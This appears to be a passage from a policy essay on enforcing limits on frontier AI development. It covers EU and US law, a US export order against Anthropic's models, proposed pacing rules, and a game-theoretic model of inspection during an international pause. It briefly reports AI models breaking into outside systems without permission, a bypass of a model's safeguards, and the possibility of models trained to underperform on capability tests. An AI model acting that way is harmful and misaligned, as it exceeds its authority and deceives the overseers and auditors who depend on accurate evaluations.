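Companies have also disclosed failures that embarrassed them. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Other developers could learn from these reports which safeguards had failed, and the White House accord now calls on companies to prevent this kind of break-in. Promises to meet and agree on standards can also help. Companies that want the same thing and only need a common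 format or test have little reason to cheat, so a promise without enforcement may be enough.

Disclosure is less dependable when it would show that managers made a bad decision. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned this from the newspaper rather than from OpenAI. Embedded evaluators might have reported it sooner, but Anthropic's started only in the autumn, and nobody has yet published a test of whether they find what a company would prefer to hide.

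The evidence is most complete for the 2023 commitments, and it shows that compliance varied widely between companies that had signed the same text. It is too early to measure compliance with the agreements of autumn 2026. No two leading developers have yet agreed on a limit to the speed of development, so there is no compliance to measure there.

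## What would enforced rules require, and what could go wrong with them?

The leading developers have not agreed on a limit to how fast companies may make AI more capable, but a government could impose one. Such a rule would need a measurable limit, a way to detect breaches, a penalty that outweighs the gain from a breach, and an authority able to impose that penalty. Each of these exists to some extent in late 2026, mostly in laws about how companies manage risk, but no country has combined all four in a rule about speed.

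### What the law already limits

The EU AI Act goes furthest. According to the European Commission, which enforces this part of it, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. They must also assess and reduce the risk that the model causes large-scale harm. New York will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), developers there will have to file disclosures, publish how they manage risk and report safety incidents. New York's legislators rewrote their law to bring it closer to California's existing law.

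A developer can meet all these duties and still develop AI as fast as it likes. The laws also depend on terms that are hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting "critical" cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of which incidents count.

Limits on the speed of AI development could be based on computing power or on estimated danger. Auditors can measure fairly objectively how much computing power a company uses for research, but that amount is only loosely related to danger. An estimate of the danger itself is more relevant, but it depends on the judgement of whoever makes it.

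### Who can look inside

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and obtain access to models for evaluation, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also commission independent evaluations that include a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

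The United States has no equivalent in law. Some companies voluntarily let in outside evaluators. One proposed US framework would require a government centre, CAISI, to evaluate each advanced model before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The centre's staff and tools would also limit how well such a rule worked.

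Checking another country is harder still, because a state can build undeclared data centres and tamper with equipment on its own soil. Inspectors would need devices that monitor what chips are doing, and none are ready yet for use between rival powers. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommended that the US government use its AI talks with China to start preparing verification measures.

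### What a breach costs

The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' revenue, so a company that thinks it has an even chance of paying the maximum faces an expected cost of about five and a half days' revenue. A breach that gains the company more than that is still profitable, by the deterrence condition from the experiments on AI agents.

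The American penalties are much smaller. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's limit is $1 million per violation. In both states the heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a developer at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

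As well as imposing fines, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Losing Europe's customers for a year would hurt most companies far more than losing 11 days' revenue. But a company that expected a breach to win it a lasting lead might accept even that loss, and if the breach led to a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to collect the fine. An enforcer would therefore have to stop the most dangerous training runs before they finished.

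### Who could impose it

The Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, but they do not let it halt a training run in California or Beijing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York has given its financial regulator broad authority to write and enforce further rules. But President Trump has tried to prevent states from regulating AI. According to Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), the companies' September accord at the White House gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

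No international body has the power either. The British think tank Chatham House considers binding rules politically untenable for both leading powers at present. The United States has no incentive to accept limits by treaty when it can regulate its own companies, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis has made inaction worse than agreement.

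China's objection applies most strongly to the kind of inspection it names. Counting chips and monitoring how data centres use them would expose less than handing over model weights, but inspectors would also learn less. Chatham House says the US government wants to shield the industry from any regulation, but in June 2026 that government forced a company to withdraw its best models.

### The order to Anthropic

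On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

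The US Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. US officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls extending them to AI models unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

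The government could enforce the order without inspectors or an agreed measure of capability because the models were already on sale and Anthropic complied. For the same reason, the case is weaker evidence that a government could enforce a limit on speed. The order controlled who could use two finished models, both of which Anthropic kept. A company training a successor in secret would have been much harder to catch.

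The reasons for the order remain in dispute. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. It understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and said that a demonstration of the bypass had turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. But David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model.

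Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein finds it plausible that export law covers a model's weights, but the weights never left Anthropic's servers, and it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

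The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request.

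The voluntary framework was reportedly finished in August, but the administration did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. A company that doesn't know where the limit is can't plan to stay within it, so it can only try to stay on good terms with whoever decides.

### Rules for one country

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used to model a race between labs, has proposed rules that the US government could impose on American companies without waiting for anyone else. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four such rules, with tentative numbers.

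| Rule | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Pause | Use all its computing power to serve outside customers |
| Fixed shares | Use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for published safety research |
| Older models only | Use no AI trained in the last nine months for AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below about 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors |

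The government could impose the pause as a stopgap with almost no preparation. The group would then choose either fixed shares or the rule on older models, and work towards the risk ceiling, which it considers the best of the four options if competent people run it. Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check compliance with any of the four.

A company required to spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety work could label ordinary research as safety work. The group would therefore make the company publish the code and results. If it used that computing power to make its models more capable, it would bear the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which could make the experiments less useful. The group would start with a share of about 5% and raise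 it if the work proved worthwhile.

The risk ceiling would reward a company for anything that lowers its risk, such as choosing a less efficient design that people can understand better. It would also let companies go faster when there was good evidence that it was safe. But 1% a month is a very high limit. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% after about 17 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the limit is high. It chose 1% as a limit the United States might manage to keep on its own while staying ahead of China.

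### Rules for several countries

The same group's Plan A, an international proposal published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only where inspectors can check.

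| | US rules alone | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must consent | The US government, with Congress for some parts | Both governments, and ideally others |
| Time gained | About a year | Years, possibly decades |
| How inspectors check | Auditors inside companies | Auditors, chip counts and monitoring devices |
| Main weakness | Foreign developers can continue | Hidden data centres, and a very fast race if the agreement ends |

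The year in the first column is the group's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. That is longer than the estimated American lead of four to eight months because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods, and would have nothing new to learn from them after a stop. An international agreement can last longer than a stop by American companies alone because it also holds China back, but only if each side can check throughout that the other is complying.

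### How long an agreement stays verifiable

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how quickly inspectors would have to find a secret programme. Discovery helps only if the other country still has time to respond, and Gan shows that this time can shrink even while both sides comply with the agreement.

The model has a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. At first, this learning accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

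Suppose both countries pause but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that research speeds up with the square root of computing power. A year into the pause, the follower has four times as much computing power and could do its own research twice as fast. Neither country's AI has improved, but a secret programme started then would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12. One started after two years would need 5.7 months. If inspectors took ten months to find such a programme, they would find one started at the beginning of the pause before it caught up, but not one started a year later.

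To find out when this would end an agreement, Gan gives each country's results illustrative values: 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 for a country that secretly advances without the other responding. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. With a chance p of being found in time, a cheat therefore expects

1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p).

This is no better than the 2.5 for keeping the agreement if p is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If inspectors would uncover a programme at an average rate of m per month, and there are w months in which discovery still helps, the chance of finding it in time is

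p = 1 − e^(−mw).

Setting p to 32% gives m = 0.383/w, so halving the time available (w) doubles the inspection rate needed (m). An agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and inspection subtracts 27m from that gain, in the same units. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. To keep m within that limit, w has to be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.9 months.

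| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1 for each country, and both prefer the agreement while it is worth more than that, which is until month 18.9. At month 24, inspections could still deter cheating, but their burden would outweigh the benefit of the agreement. The pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years, or 60 months.

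How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of inspection keeps it going until month 31.8 of a three-year pause, and doubling that cost means it never starts. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, the agreement ends earlier, in month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, which is too fast for any agreement to hold at the original inspection cost. Requiring both sides to do the same safety research, and verifying that they do it, extends the agreement to month 25.5 because keeping it becomes more valuable.

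Nobody knows the real values, and Gan does not present the result as a forecast. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe, an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to respond is not credible. The basic result depends less on the assumed values than the dates do. The time to respond shrinks as long as computing power keeps growing during the pause.

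Gan's model treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in the main example the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final level of capability first. The clock therefore matters only if a temporary lead could do lasting damage. The model also takes the growth in computing power as given. An agreement that limited new chips as well would slow the clock, but both countries would lose some of the ordinary benefits of AI.

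Deterrence could also fail. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to discourage a government that makes Gan's calculation, but a desperate or overconfident one might still try to cheat, and it would succeed about two times in three.

### An enforcer with favourites

The order to Anthropic alarmed many of the people who want rules for AI developers. The government was already in court with the company over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models without restrictions, and reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a secret system invites abuse. A president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delay a company's release while approving one from a competitor that the president's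 family had invested in. These cases are hypothetical and the group leans left, but the free-market R Street Institute also objects to the order. Its essay *The Fable Fiasco* describes the order as the mandatory preclearance that the White House had just disavowed, with even less process than the voluntary framework.

One reply is to write the safeguards into law. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, but wants the power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Days before the order reached his company, Amodei had similarly proposed letting the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism.

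The choice of limit also affects how easily an enforcer can abuse it. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing power applies equally to every leading company, and that secretly exempting one would be a clear offence that could be proved. Bias in the risk assessments used to enforce a risk ceiling is much harder to prove, because the assessor can always call it a matter of judgement. The group therefore trusts a dishonest government least with a risk ceiling, although it prefers that limit in theory.

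Companies could also capture the enforcer. Chatham House reports that the EU set aside about €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. Regulators that can't match the industry's salaries or computing power may have to rely on what companies say their models can do. Auditors based inside companies would reduce that dependence, but they might come to share the companies' point of view.

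### Developers outside the rules

Any rule that binds only some developers helps the others, at least at first. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, China would too, because it would have less to copy. American companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft. If they raced ahead with poor security, China might steal the results. And if China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

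Gan's calculations support part of this reply, but they also show that a badly chosen rule could make things worse. If both countries race in the model, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. It falls to 41% under a rule that lets American companies use no more than 5% of computing power for capability research and requires them to use 25% for safety. This rule is close to the AI Futures Project's fixed shares. But a ceiling on monthly risk raises the chance from 80% to 97%, and a rule that allows only older models to do AI research raises it to 87%, although both rules make the leading country's own AI safer.

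This is because the ceiling and the rule on older models hold the leader back mostly near the end, when its AI is most capable. The follower then has time to catch up, so two countries have extremely dangerous AI instead of one. Fixed shares spread the delay over the whole period. The AI Futures Project considers this a drawback, because it wants most of the extra time to come late, when capable AIs can help with safety research.

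Much depends on what the follower does. In Gan's model, the follower races whatever happens and learns about safety at half the leader's rate. The AI Futures Project would relax the ceiling if China accelerated, but thinks China might slow down too. Gan's figures also assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final level safely. Without that assumption, the risk is still 86% under the fixed shares, compared with 99% in a race.

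An enforcer can also drive away customers. After the June order, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that buyers abroad would learn not to rely on American AI. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. Building it would add developers that American rules can't reach. Predictable rules should drive away fewer customers than a sudden order, since a foreign hospital or bank can plan for a slower schedule but not for losing a model overnight.

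### Rules that age

A limit based on the computing power used to train a model weakens quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in an earlier report that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train, which only a few companies could afford, would cost about $1 million five years later, and thousands of organisations could build one.

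New York's legislators replaced a definition based on computing power with the $500 million revenue threshold. A revenue threshold does not go out of date when chips improve, but it can miss a government laboratory or a new company with rich investors, since either may have no revenue. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government test what models can do and adjust the required shares accordingly. This would keep a rule current unless companies trained their models to do badly on the tests, and the group thinks auditors could usually detect such training.

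Gan's clock can also make a rule outdated, since an inspection schedule that works in the first year of a pause may be useless in the third. An agreement could include a schedule that tightens over time, or set an earlier date for the restart. Settling this at the outset is probably easier than asking a rival for stricter inspections later, when the rival may suspect an ulterior motive.

### Could rules provoke a race?

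A developer that expects a limit next year has a reason to hurry this year. Companies could prepare even for a pause by stockpiling training data in advance. The chips that accumulate during a long pause are a greater danger. Under Gan's assumptions, each side would have 64 times as much computing power after three years, so research would go eight times as fast if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project also worries about this, and Plan A includes a mechanism called "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with it.

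A pause also gives safety researchers time, and in Gan's model this outweighs the faster restart. A three-year pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 2.3%. But that figure assumes that both comply until the end, that safety research keeps making steady progress without more capable models to study, and that the first country to finish makes the world safe. If the last assumption is wrong, most of the benefit disappears, and a two-year pause that both sides observe still leaves a 79% risk.

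Inspections can themselves cause alarm. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. If a government refused inspectors for that reason, its rival could easily wrongly conclude that it was cheating and speed up its own work. Wider access would help less than methods that let inspectors confirm one fact, such as how much computing power goes to customers, without seeing anything else.

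### Several authorities with different powers

In *Who governs the swarm?*, the physicist Andrea Baronchelli (2026) questions the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that only a single sovereign can cure disorder. The paper is about AI agents that bargain on people's behalf, not the companies that develop them. Baronchelli expects that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers an arrangement like the one in markets, where different institutions hold different powers. His practical test is whether a person harmed by what many agents did together can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

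The idea also applies fairly well to developers. One body could inspect companies without the power to punish them, another could suspend a model for a few weeks, and a court could decide whether the suspension should continue. An official with a grudge would then need others' help to act on it. In the simulated town with a dishonest host, cheating stopped once every organisation checked the record for itself.

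Authority over AI companies is divided mostly by accident. The Commission, two American states and the Commerce Department each have some power over the same companies, but none covers the whole problem, and nobody settles conflicts between them. This is closer to what Baronchelli expects than to what he wants. Anthropic's customers outside the United States, who lost access to Fable 5 overnight, would have struggled to find anyone with the authority to hear their complaint.

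Dividing power also slows decisions, and an agreement between rivals may not have time to wait. In Gan's example, a two-month delay between discovering a secret programme and responding to it cut the life of the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9. If three institutions had to approve every response, a cheat could count on their disagreements to delay it. One body may therefore need the power to suspend a model or restart a programme within days, as long as its decision lapses unless a court or legislature confirms it.
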